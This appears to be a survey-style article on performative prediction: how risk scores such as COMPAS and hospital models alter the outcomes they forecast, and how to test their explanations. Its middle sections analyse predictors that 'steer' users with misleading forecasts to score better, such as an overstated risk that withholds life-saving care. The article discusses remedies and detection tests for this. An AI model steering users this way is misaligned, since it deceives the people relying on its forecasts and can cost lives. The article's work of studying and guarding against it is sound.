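Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who claimed in 1928 that influential economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (writing about prices) and Herbert Simon (writing about elections) replied that a public prediction can come true if the outcome changes continuously with the prediction. Simon's argument can be drawn in a square with the announcement on one axis and the outcome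 on the other. An unbroken curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where announcement and outcome are equal. With the 20% threshold, the curve jumps from 40% down to 10% and never touches the diagonal.

In practice, doctors rarely all start treating at the same announced risk. If the share of patients they treat rises evenly from none at an announced risk of 20% to all at 30%, the curve has no break, and an announcement of 25% is self-consistent.

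Outcomes can also move towards a prediction. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models this as R(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where q is the probability without any announcement and α is the strength of the prediction's influence. If q is 30% and α is 0.9, announcing a forecast of 80% raises the probability to 75%. The forecast then looks nearly right because it is only 5 points too high, although it was 50 points above the probability without an announcement.

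Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that predictions can be calibrated even when there is a jump, provided they can be random. With the 20% threshold, a model could announce 20% for a random two-thirds of the patients and 19.9% for the rest. The first group gets the treatment and 10% of them die, while the second group does not and 40% die. Overall, 20% die, which matches the announcements under any test that cannot distinguish 19.9% from 20%. But identical patients are now treated or left untreated at random, and twice as many people die as if everyone had been treated. Perdomo also warns that such calibrated predictions can be very poor and may explain none of the variation in outcomes.

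### Stable and optimal predictions

Developers usually retrain a model when outcomes stop matching its predictions. This works in the 31% case. A model trained on untreated patients predicts that 40% will die, but 28% do. The retrained model predicts 28%, and 31.6% die. Each round of retraining removes 70% of the remaining distance to the self-consistent value. With the strict threshold, the predictions alternate between 40% and 10% forever. With the gradual threshold, a self-consistent value exists, but retraining doesn't reach it. A prediction of 26% leads to an outcome of 22%, a prediction of 22% leads to 34%, and after that the predictions alternate between 10% and 40%.

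Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, an earlier paper with the same main title as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey, gave a general theory of such loops. Let θ be the settings of a model, D(θ) the distribution of cases that results from using it, and ℓ(Z; θ) its loss on a case Z. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the cases it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

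A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the cases that this one produces:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, with Z drawn from D(θ*)

A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere) and the cases respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

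The two definitions give different answers in the 31% case. With squared error as the loss, the stable announcement is 30.8%, and its performative risk is 0.2130. The optimal announcement is 34.4%, and its performative risk is 0.2109, although only 29.7% of the patients then die. Overstating the risk persuades more users to act, which makes deaths rarer and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which improves predictions for the world as it is. The 34.4% prediction does better only because it changes what users do. On the cases produced by the stable announcement, its loss would be 0.2143, compared with 0.2130 for the stable prediction.

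Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, a developer needs only the cases that the present model produced, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model. They consider the optimal model typically more desirable because its loss is lower. It is doubtful that this makes it better for a user who relies on the number, since the developer knows that the optimal number here is wrong by almost five points.

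### Good discrimination after harm

Many hospitals would judge a model in use by whether it still ranks patients well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can go wrong. Its example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival and stops giving radiotherapy to the patients with the worst outlook, who have fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefited most.

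In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. Once the hospital uses the model, survival in the fast-growing group halves, which doubles the gap between the groups. The AUROC therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.71, and the model appears to have improved.

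The formal result covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature, one treatment, and a hospital that previously treated either everybody or nobody. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold, so treatment changes for only one of the two groups defined by the feature. The mix of patients stays the same. van Amsterdam and colleagues call the model *harmful* if the group whose treatment changes does worse than before, and *self-fulfilling* if the AUROC stays the same or rises. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the hospital used to treat everybody, the model is both harmful and self-fulfilling when the treatment helps the group that loses it and doesn't harm the other.

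Because only one group changes, the past policy and the direction of the change in AUROC are enough to tell harm from benefit:

| Past policy | New policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat everybody | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat nobody | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everybody | Treat only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
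| Treat nobody | Treat only patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The bottom row includes a common kind of success in medicine, where doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that nobody received before, and it works. That group's risk moves closer to everyone else's, so the model ranks patients less well. If a hospital dropped the model for this reason, it would give up a treatment policy that saves lives.

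In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUROC rose by more than 0.1. They also point to a real score, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer. As in the radiotherapy example, it is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from futile treatment. They do not show that the score has harmed anyone.

In their second result, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that is calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it. Each group's outcome rate must then be the same in both periods, so for each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. With the 20% threshold, a model trained on untreated patients predicts 40%, and it loses its calibration because the treatment then saves 30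 patients in every 100. The self-consistent 31% does not contradict the theorem, since it is calibrated after release but not on the untreated patients.

The conclusion depends on the model having a single yes-or-no feature. In a model with many features, different kinds of patients can share a score. If a new treatment lowers the risk of one kind from 30% to 10% and raises the risk of another, equally common kind from 30% to 50%, the average stays at 30% and the model stays calibrated, even though every one of these patients' risks has changed. The table also does not apply where doctors already treated some patients and not others, which is the usual situation. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave both cases to later work.

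### From a risk score to a prison sentence

American courts often receive a risk score with the report that helps them decide a sentence. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen (2023), in *Making a Murderer*, argue that an explanation of such a tool must cover how it affects the people it scores, as well as how it calculates their scores. They call this *explainability-in-context*. For a score that predicts reoffending, the explanation must cover how the score affects the sentence and how the sentence affects reoffending.

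Their main case is Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors in Wisconsin accused of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rated him as likely to reoffend. The report to the court warned against using the score to decide on probation or the severity of the sentence. The judge nevertheless cited the score, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. Loomis then received the maximum penalty on two counts.

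When he challenged the sentence, the court replied that it would have imposed the same sentence without considering the score. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen object that this is the wrong comparison, because to rule out an influence, the court would have to show that it would have given the same sentence if the score had been *low*. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as one factor among many.

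Khosrowi and van Basshuysen cite studies in which offenders who went to prison reoffended more than similar offenders who did not. People can lose their jobs, homes and family ties when they go to prison, and they meet other criminals there. These comparisons may be confounded, because judges tend to imprison the people they consider dangerous. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a proof of concept and do not identify a real crime that a risk score caused.

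The kind of explanation they want could look like this, with invented numbers. A defendant has a 30% risk of reoffending after probation and a 50% risk after prison. Judges imprison such defendants 80% of the time if the score is high and 40% if it is low. The risk is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46% after a high score and 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 30% = 38% after a low one, so the high score itself adds 8 percentage points. Neither a list of the tool's inputs nor its accuracy in past cases would reveal this.

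### Whether only independent causes should count

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen also propose a rule that a prediction of reoffending should ideally be based only on causes that do not depend on the prediction itself. In their example, judges used to imprison people with blue hair more often, and prison makes people reoffend. Blue hair then predicts reoffending, but only because of how judges treated people who had it. A tool that used blue hair as a predictor would repeat the old injustice and appear accurate, so the rule is right to exclude it.

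The rule works less well for the sentence itself. If the score influences the sentence, prison depends on the prediction, so the rule excludes prison's effect. For the defendant above, excluding it gives 30%, which is not neutral because it is the prediction for probation. If the judge will choose prison whatever the score, 30% is 20 points too low.

The rule can also exclude facts that a judge needs. Suppose age makes no difference to reoffending after probation, but prison does much more damage to an 18-year-old than to a 40-year-old. Age then matters only if the judge chooses prison. The score can influence that choice, so the rule would exclude age, even though a defendant's youth is an excellent reason to choose probation.

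The rule is also difficult to apply to records. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen suggest comparing people who received the same sentence, as a crude check. If blue hair affects reoffending only by leading to prison, it should not predict reoffending among prisoners. But suppose that half of all defendants are dangerous, whatever their hair colour, and that judges imprison everyone with blue hair but only the dangerous people among the rest. If 60% of dangerous people and 20% of others reoffend, then 40% of the blue-haired prisoners reoffend, against 60% of the other prisoners. Blue hair appears to reduce reoffending, although it has no effect on it. The comparison fails because judges acted on how dangerous defendants were, which the records leave out.

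Their more practical demand, a separate prediction for each type of sentence, avoids the first two problems. The judge would see 30% for probation and 50% for prison, the defendant's age would count wherever it matters, and blue hair would not count if the analysis had dealt with confounding. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen knew of no risk tool that could do this. The developers of an older score that strongly influenced COMPAS had acknowledged that it ignored any effect of the sentence. A gap between the two predictions shows that the sentence matters, but one needs evidence about judges to show that the score influenced the sentence.

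### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Explanations can also change behaviour. A *recourse explanation* tells a rejected applicant what to change to succeed next time. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interviews. The model has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A recourse explanation could therefore advise an applicant to get a master's degree or to become more active on GitHub.

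A degree teaches people to program, so it will still be a sign of skill after many applicants have earned one. GitHub activity is mostly an effect of being a good programmer, and software can fake it. If many applicants follow advice to increase their activity, it stops indicating skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the company rejects them again. König and colleagues show that advice can invalidate itself in this way if it changes effects of the outcome or depends on them. In their experiments, advice designed to improve applicants' real qualifications remained valid in a wide range of settings, but finding such advice requires knowing which features are causes of the outcome.

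### When a predictor gains by steering

The 34.4% announcement shows that a predictor can gain accuracy by misleading its users. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how general this problem is. A *scoring rule* rewards a forecaster based on the forecast and the outcome. It is *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast earns the highest expected reward. That guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome.

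Without that assumption, any strictly proper scoring rule can favor a forecast that is not self-consistent. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule, and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is a world where that forecast is the only self-consistent one but another forecast scores higher. They also prove that in a world drawn at random, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it rules out some outcome entirely.

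The more strongly people respond to a forecast, the further the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. When there are two outcomes and forecasts are scored by squared error, the gap is at most the slope of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the 31% case, the slope is 0.3 and the forecast of 34.4% is 15.6 points from 50%, so the limit is 4.7 points. The forecast overstates the risk by exactly that amount.

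For two outcomes and a known limit on the slope, other scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small. But the penalty for a given mistake must then vary enormously across probabilities, so a model trained with such a rule may be inaccurate over much of the range. For three or more outcomes, no rule can make the error arbitrarily small in every case. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes and squared error. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, which is too large to ignore.

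In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes an AI forecast of whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Squared error is the same for 10% and 90%, so it doesn't favor the forecast under which the bank probably survives. The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which produces a run 94.6% of the time.

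Most models do not choose their predictions in this way. Ordinary training, like retraining, holds the observed outcomes fixed while it improves the predictions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when such methods converge, they lead to self-consistent forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists several ways steering could still arise. A model may learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. Competition may select for steering, as when a company tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that proves most accurate in use. A model may also apply what it learned from historical data to a setting where it has influence.

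In Hudson's medical example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without that care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction for these patients is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care, so 90% of them die. In the earlier case with a 20% threshold, the best-scoring announcement is exactly 20%, and everyone gets treated. Whether the incentive to score well leads to treatment depends on which side of the threshold allows the smaller error.

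### Choosing among self-consistent answers

Requiring self-consistency would rule out the 100% forecast of a bank run, but it would leave a choice between 10%, 60% and 90%. With retraining, the final forecast depends on where the process starts. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) worries that a capable predictor could use this choice to bring about the future it prefers. He proposes that it report a set of probabilities determined by a rule that gives it no choice.

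In the simplest version, the answer is an interval. It starts at the probability without a forecast and widens until it contains the probability that would result from any narrower answer a reader could take from it. Suppose the risk of a bank run is 40% without a forecast, and a range never provokes a more extreme reaction than the single values inside it. The rule then gives 10% to 40%. It gives the same interval for the patients with the 20% threshold, for whom no single number works, if nobody acts without a forecast.

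In the 31% case, however, the same rule gives 28% to 40%, although a single number would have been correct. The interval also does not help the doctor decide whether to treat, because it does not give the risk under each action.

### One prediction for each action

A predictor that gives a separate risk for each action has fewer ways to influence the outcome. "40% without the treatment and 10% with it" stays true whatever the doctor decides. But this removes only the influence that passes through the listed action. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that predicts the risk of default at each interest rate. If a high predicted risk leads the bank to charge a high rate, that no longer makes the prediction wrong, but customers can still change their payment habits to look safer. The actions must also be specific. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a prediction about each restaurant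 but not about each dish, so the predictions can still influence what he orders.

Making a separate prediction for each action gives the predictor a new way to steer the user, because the outcome tests only the prediction for the action the user takes. In Hudson's hospital example, the honest predictions are that 90% of patients die without extra care and 20% die with it. The doctor would then choose the care, which makes the outcome less predictable. If the predictor instead claims that 95% die with the care, the doctor withholds it. The predictor gets a good score for the 90% prediction, and nobody tests the 95% one. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all actions and outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single predictor and the user always takes the action that looks best.

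Hudson solves this by making two or more predictors compete. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the total is always zero. For each action, the user believes the most favourable prediction any of them gives.

Suppose both predictors in the hospital claim a 95% chance of death with extra care. The doctor withholds it, and both score zero. If one predictor switches to the honest 20%, the doctor gives the care and 20% of the patients die. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and it averages −0.50 for the honest predictor and −2.41 for the other. The honest predictor therefore gains 1.91 and its rival loses the same amount, so the shared lie does not last. Neither predictor gains from making the outcome more predictable, because this would help its rival equally.

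Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the best action and receives honest predictions about it. He also proves that, among rules that treat actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum scores of this form can achieve this. The proofs assume that all predictors know the true probabilities, and even then, predictions about the rejected actions may be somewhat wrong. If the predictors are imperfect, a user who believes the most favourable prediction would favour predictions that are too optimistic. Hudson acknowledges that users may not want to discard the other predictions, and shows that averaging the predictions also works for two predictors if the user's preferences meet a standard condition.

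He tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained alone, with a direct incentive to steer, became more accurate about the actions users took but less accurate about actions in general. The users' results also stopped improving early. With competing predictions, accuracy and results both kept rising. Competition also removed steering that a model had already learned. The idea has not yet passed a test on real decisions.

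### Predictions that nobody reads

Another approach is to withhold some predictions from users and train the model only on those cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes this design, the *counterfactual oracle*, in which an answer is occasionally erased before anyone sees it, and the system always predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to steer, because what happens when people read an answer no longer affects the reward.

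Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, since the person who asked does read it. How useful the answer is depends on what users do without a prediction. If they never treat these patients, the answer is 40%, which is the risk without treatment and a good basis for a decision. If they treat half of them, the answer is 25%, which is an ordinary prediction under past practice but doesn't show that the risk is 40% without treatment and 10% with it. Withholding predictions prevents steering, but the predictions still depend on an assumed treatment policy.

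In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose that the effects of a released answer should never influence training. Their predictor could still forecast what its own answers will cause, but training would not favour versions whose answers have convenient effects. They prove that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor if danger requires many coordinated errors and such combinations of errors are rare among the models from which training starts. The paper sets requirements for this system but does not build it. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or misuse, and users can still change their behaviour after reading an accurate forecast.

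### When an action model reveals steering

An action model can reveal a prediction's influence if it takes the announced prediction as an input. A developer can then compare the actions it predicts after different announcements, or after none. In Hudson's hospital, such a model would predict extra care for patients with an announced risk of 71% but not for those at 70%. If many patients were scored at exactly 70% and most of them died, that would be strong evidence of steering, or at least that the model that assigns the scores had learned its users' threshold.

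Most predictions are meant to inform decisions, so influence by itself is not evidence of steering. In the 31% case, the action model would show that users treat 34.4% of patients after the optimal announcement and 30.8% after the stable one. Neither treatment rate looks wrong. The sign of a problem is the gap between the announced 34.4% and the 29.7% of patients who then die, and only outcome data can show it.

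An action model trained only on records from before the release cannot reveal steering. No action model can reveal steering through an action not on its list, such as a customer changing his payment habits.

Problems with a self-consistent prediction are harder to detect. If the newspaper forecasts a 90% risk of a bank run, an accurate action model predicts that many readers will withdraw their money. They do, and the run follows as often as forecast. A forecast of 10% would have been just as accurate, but nobody can discover this without knowing how readers would respond to it, and the records may contain no such forecast. The false 95% in Hudson's hospital is hard to detect for the same reason. The action model correctly predicts that doctors will withhold the extra care, and the 95% remains untested until somebody gives that care to some patients.

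*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a direct test for predictors that can read instructions. Researchers tell the model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then repeat the question but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. A different answer proves little, because the forecast should change when people intend to follow it, even if the model isn't trying to influence them. A preference for simple experiments with easily predicted results is suspicious if it appears only when the model is told that the researchers will follow its prediction.

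## Testing the explanation

Steering is hard to detect, but a hospital can test most parts of an explanation with ordinary records. A full explanation includes the score, the probability of each later action, and the risk under each action. It makes sense to start with the tests that require the least work.

| Test | Sign of failure | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare the action probabilities with what doctors did | Only 50% of patients with a 70% probability got the treatment | Treatment records, ready within days or weeks |
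| Weight the risks per action by those probabilities and add them up | The sum differs from the score | A calculation |
| Use the model where doctors follow a different policy | Its errors change in ways the explanation did not predict | Treatments and outcomes from a second site |
| Compare the risks per action with a trial | The predicted benefit falls outside the trial's range | A suitable trial, which may not exist |
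| Give the explanation to some users and not to others | Both groups understand the score and decide equally well | Many hours from skilled people |

### Whether doctors act as forecast

Action probabilities are forecasts, so a modeller can check their calibration as they would for any risk score. They have to check each hospital and year separately, because errors can cancel out when the data are combined. Suppose one hospital gives a drug to 90% of a certain kind of patient, and another hospital of the same size gives it to 50%. A predicted probability of 70% would match the combined rate, but it would be 20 percentage points too low for the first hospital and 20 too high for the second.

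Such differences are common. Before testing their sepsis displays, Sivaraman and colleagues followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds and found that practice varied dramatically even between units of one hospital system. Practice recorded in health records can also vary substantially from year to year, according to *Validation is not enough*. Comparisons of small units need to allow for chance variation, though. With 50 patients and a true treatment rate of 70%, chance can produce an observed rate anywhere from 57% to 83%.

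To check whether an explanation describes the assumed policy correctly, the modeller should test it on patients who were not in the training data but come from the same hospitals and years. If the probabilities are wrong for these patients, the action model is wrong. If they are right for these patients but wrong for this year's, the explanation described the past correctly, but the score now assumes habits that doctors have given up.

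Good calibration doesn't show that a treatment matters, as the earlier example of patients B and C showed.

### Whether the parts add up to the score

The weighted risks should add up to the score for each kind of patient, not just on average. For patient B, 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 23% = 4%. Suppose the explanation wrongly puts the risk without treatment at 10%. The sum falls only to 3.35%, a difference that is easy to dismiss as rounding or noise. But a doctor who relied on the explanation would underestimate the risk of withholding treatment by more than half. Because each risk is weighted by how often doctors take that action, the check is weakest for rare actions, which are often the ones a user is asking about.

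Confounded risks can also pass the check. In the earlier example of a drug that seemed to kill, half the patients got the drug, and 27.3% of them died, compared with 7.6% of the others. These risks pass because their average, 17.45%, equals the share of all patients who died. The correct risks under intervention, 16.5% and 22%, fail because they average 19.25%.

The sum has to match the score only if each risk describes past patients who received that action. If the risks are instead predictions under intervention, a gap can mean that doctors based their choices on something the score leaves out. Adjusting correct risks until their sum matched the score would make them less accurate.

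### Moving the model to another hospital

An explanation also implies a forecast for places where doctors act differently. In the invented asthma example, the score is 7% because 90% of the patients go to intensive care. If a hospital sends only 10%, the explanation implies that 23% will die, so the score should be 16 points too low there. A modeller can make this forecast from the new hospital's treatment rates alone, then check it against the hospital's deaths. If only 7% die, either intensive care prevents fewer deaths than the explanation implied or the hospital's patients differ in some other way.

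Models often lose accuracy at a new site for reasons unrelated to treatment. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes an outside evaluation in which the Epic sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. We cannot tell from these figures whether the model performed poorly because of differences in treatment, patients or record-keeping.

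Moving a model from archived to live data can by itself reduce its accuracy. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models inside hospital records, reports a "silent trial" in which 12 models for laboratory tests made live predictions before any clinical use. Their AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past records. One possible reason is that some of the archived data were not available to the models in live use.

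Comparing patients within the new hospital helps to separate these causes. If treatment is the main reason, the score's error should change most for patients whose treatment differs most between the two hospitals, and hardly at all for patients who would get the same care at both. If the error changes equally for everyone, treatment is probably not the main reason. When Aikodon and colleagues moved their model from Boston to Amsterdam, they could check only its treatment forecasts, because it does not predict deaths.

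### Comparing the risks with trials

A trial is the best check on the predicted risks under each action because chance decides who gets the treatment. The modeller enters each participant's baseline characteristics into the model, averages the predicted risks with and without treatment, and compares the difference between the two averages with the trial's result. Two attempts from earlier sections did badly on this check. The weighted statin model underestimated the benefit, and the treatment effects that Sperrin and colleagues estimated from records had the wrong sign.

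Passing this test may be weak evidence for a model if the trial is small. If 10% of 1,000 untreated patients die and 7% of 1,000 treated patients die, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit is about 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points. A model that predicts a benefit of 1 point and a model that predicts 5 would both pass. Matching the average benefit also doesn't show that a model can identify which patients benefit.

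Many decisions have no suitable trial. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tests the sepsis system from the earlier display study in two other ways. Here the system recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk. The first test reweighted the records of 6,928 patients to estimate the results of always following the system. Its recommendations scored 2.97 points better than the doctors' decisions on a scale that combines survival with changes in severity (95% range 1.22 to 4.61). In cases where the viable treatments varied widely, they scored 1.43 points worse, though that difference could be due to chance. The same confounding can distort both the reweighting and the system's risk estimates, so this is not an independent test.

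For their second substitute, the researchers had five specialists rate every treatment option for six complicated cases without seeing the system's output. Always following the system would have led to a top-rated choice in 31.8% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for doctors deciding alone. The ratings are opinions, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. Still, a doctor should hesitate to read such risks as a ranking of treatments.

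Randomised trials of risk scores provide a different kind of evidence. Imai and colleagues applied their triage score, which can account for the outcomes under each decision, to their own trial of a pretrial risk score, and reached substantively different conclusions about which decision rules are best. But such trials usually randomise whether a judge sees the risk score, not whether the defendant is jailed, so estimates of the risks under detention and release still rest on assumptions.

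### What users do with the explanation

No published experiment seems to have compared the decisions of users who saw only a score with those of users who also saw the expected treatments. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a similar experiment but does not run it. Clinicians would get the same cases and predictions, but one group would see only the risk, while the other would also see similar patients and their outcomes. The idea would fail if the second group was no more confident and made no better decisions, or if its decisions about referral and escalation were less appropriate.

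The sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is the closest evidence on decision quality. They registered their plan in advance and analysed responses from 228 American critical-care physicians, who were offered $75 each and took a median of 18 minutes. Each doctor chose treatments for four to six of the complicated cases, with advice on all but one. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of advice a doctor saw.

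| Advice | Doctors who chose a top-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.1% | |
| The treatment with the lowest risk | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and it did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid (p = 0.002). When the recommendation was poor, doctors often improved on it by choosing a similar plan, such as the same fluids with one vasopressor instead of several. The accuracy of a display is therefore a poor predictor of the decisions people will make with it.

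These doctors saw treatments to choose or avoid. An action model instead describes what doctors usually do, but readers may treat that as advice too. In the earlier think-aloud study of 25 physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues observed four cases in which seeing that few colleagues had chosen a plan turned a doctor against it. For one patient, every doctor who saw that most colleagues had withheld vasopressors gave fluids instead. Even mentioning a treatment had an effect. For another patient, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no display. The study did not measure whether the decisions were good, but it suggests that an explanation meant to reveal an assumed policy could also make doctors more likely to follow it.

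Users may also ignore what a tool shows them. Some clinicians who tried the sepsis prototype in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) wanted it to show how treatments might affect a patient. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each job seeker, based on estimated effects, and largely ignored it.

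A direct test should measure understanding separately from decisions. Researchers could use simulated patients, for whom they know the right answers, and ask doctors what percentage would die if the treatment were unavailable. For patients A and B, who both have a score of 4%, the right answers are 4% and 23%.

The result can also depend on how researchers distribute the predictions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulates judges who respond differently depending on how many of their cases come with a prediction. The estimated effect on decisions for non-white women changed by up to a factor of ten depending on whether those cases were spread evenly among judges or one judge got more of them. The estimate for white men hardly changed. Doctors in the sepsis experiment saw advice on most of their cases, so they might react differently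 in a hospital where advice is rare.

### Why a good model can seem to decay

Once doctors act on a score, the outcomes no longer show how accurate it was. Suppose a model raises alerts for 200 patients, 100 of whom would die under past practice. Because of the alerts, doctors treat 100 more of these patients than before and save 40 of them, so only 60 of the 200 die. The share of correct alerts seems to have fallen from 50% to 30%, although the model is the same.

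Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this pattern in 2019, noting that a model appears to degrade faster when it and the treatments it prompts work better. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated how much worse a model can appear than it is. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was about 65% too low in relative terms, and the measured share of bad outcomes that the model caught was about 40% too low.

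Their remedy is to add back the deaths that the extra treatment prevented. In the example, the treatment lowers the risk of death by 40 percentage points, and the share of patients treated rises from 10% to 20%. The model has therefore changed the overall death rate by

(−40% × 0.20) − (−40% × 0.10) = −4%

That is 40 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. All 40 were among the 20% of patients with alerts, so the correction for that group is 4% / 0.20 = 20 points, which brings the share of correct alerts back to 50%. The corrected figures closely matched the true ones in the simulations. The method requires an unconfounded estimate of the treatment's effect and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. Hiding the score for randomly chosen patients would remove the need for both, but it becomes hard to justify once doctors rely on the score.

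Retraining on the new outcomes can make the apparent decay real. The model is then trained to rate patients like those whom doctors saved as low-risk, much as the pneumonia models were with asthma patients. Vaid and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly rates as low-risk) after one round of retraining. When a hospital trained a model to predict death after already using one for kidney injury, the new model lost 8% to 15%. Two models introduced together reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

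The size of these losses depends on how the simulated doctors respond. But the results imply that a score can become less accurate because of treatments that a different score prompted, so an explanation may have to include other models in use. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response and recommend modelling the outcome and the treatments together. Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, because most remedies depend on that information.

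### Why hospitals should record the scores they show

To learn what a score does to its users, an analyst needs to know the expected outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction ŷ, whatever the model would normally have predicted:

E[Y | x, do(ŷ)]

An obvious approach is to train a second model on records of x, ŷ and the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this fails in general. Most scores are a fixed function of x, so patients with the same features all received the same score. The records then cannot separate the effect of being at high risk from the effect of being *labelled* high-risk. The paper gives three conditions under which they can:

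- Similar patients receive different scores by chance, for example because the developers add noise to protect privacy. This reveals the effect only of scores that such patients had some chance of receiving.
- The score is a more complicated function of x than the direct relation between x and the outcome. If that relation is a straight line but the score contains x², any x² pattern in the outcomes must come from the score's influence. The analyst has to know that the relation is a straight line, and the two effects must simply add up.
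- The predictions come in categories. If risk rises smoothly with x but the label switches from "low" to "high" at a threshold, a jump in outcomes at the threshold is the effect of the label. To extend the result to patients far from the threshold, the analyst again has to assume that the effects add up.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on census data with simulated reactions to the predictions. When none of the conditions held, forecasts under a new model were worse with the old score as an input than without it. When any one of them held, including the old score removed the extra error, and a small amount of noise was enough to achieve this. The theory assumes that a person's score affects only that person, which is false if a high score gets one patient the last intensive care bed and another patient goes without.

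All three methods need a record of the scores that users saw. Without one, predictions of outcomes under a new model will be less accurate the more its scores differ from the old ones and the more strongly people respond to scores. Recalculating the old scores from archived data is a poor substitute because, as the *DEPLOYR* trial suggests, that data can differ from what the model had at the time. A useful log would contain the score, the inputs the model used, the model version, the time, whether anyone opened the score, and any explanation shown with it.

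### When a pilot confirms a prediction

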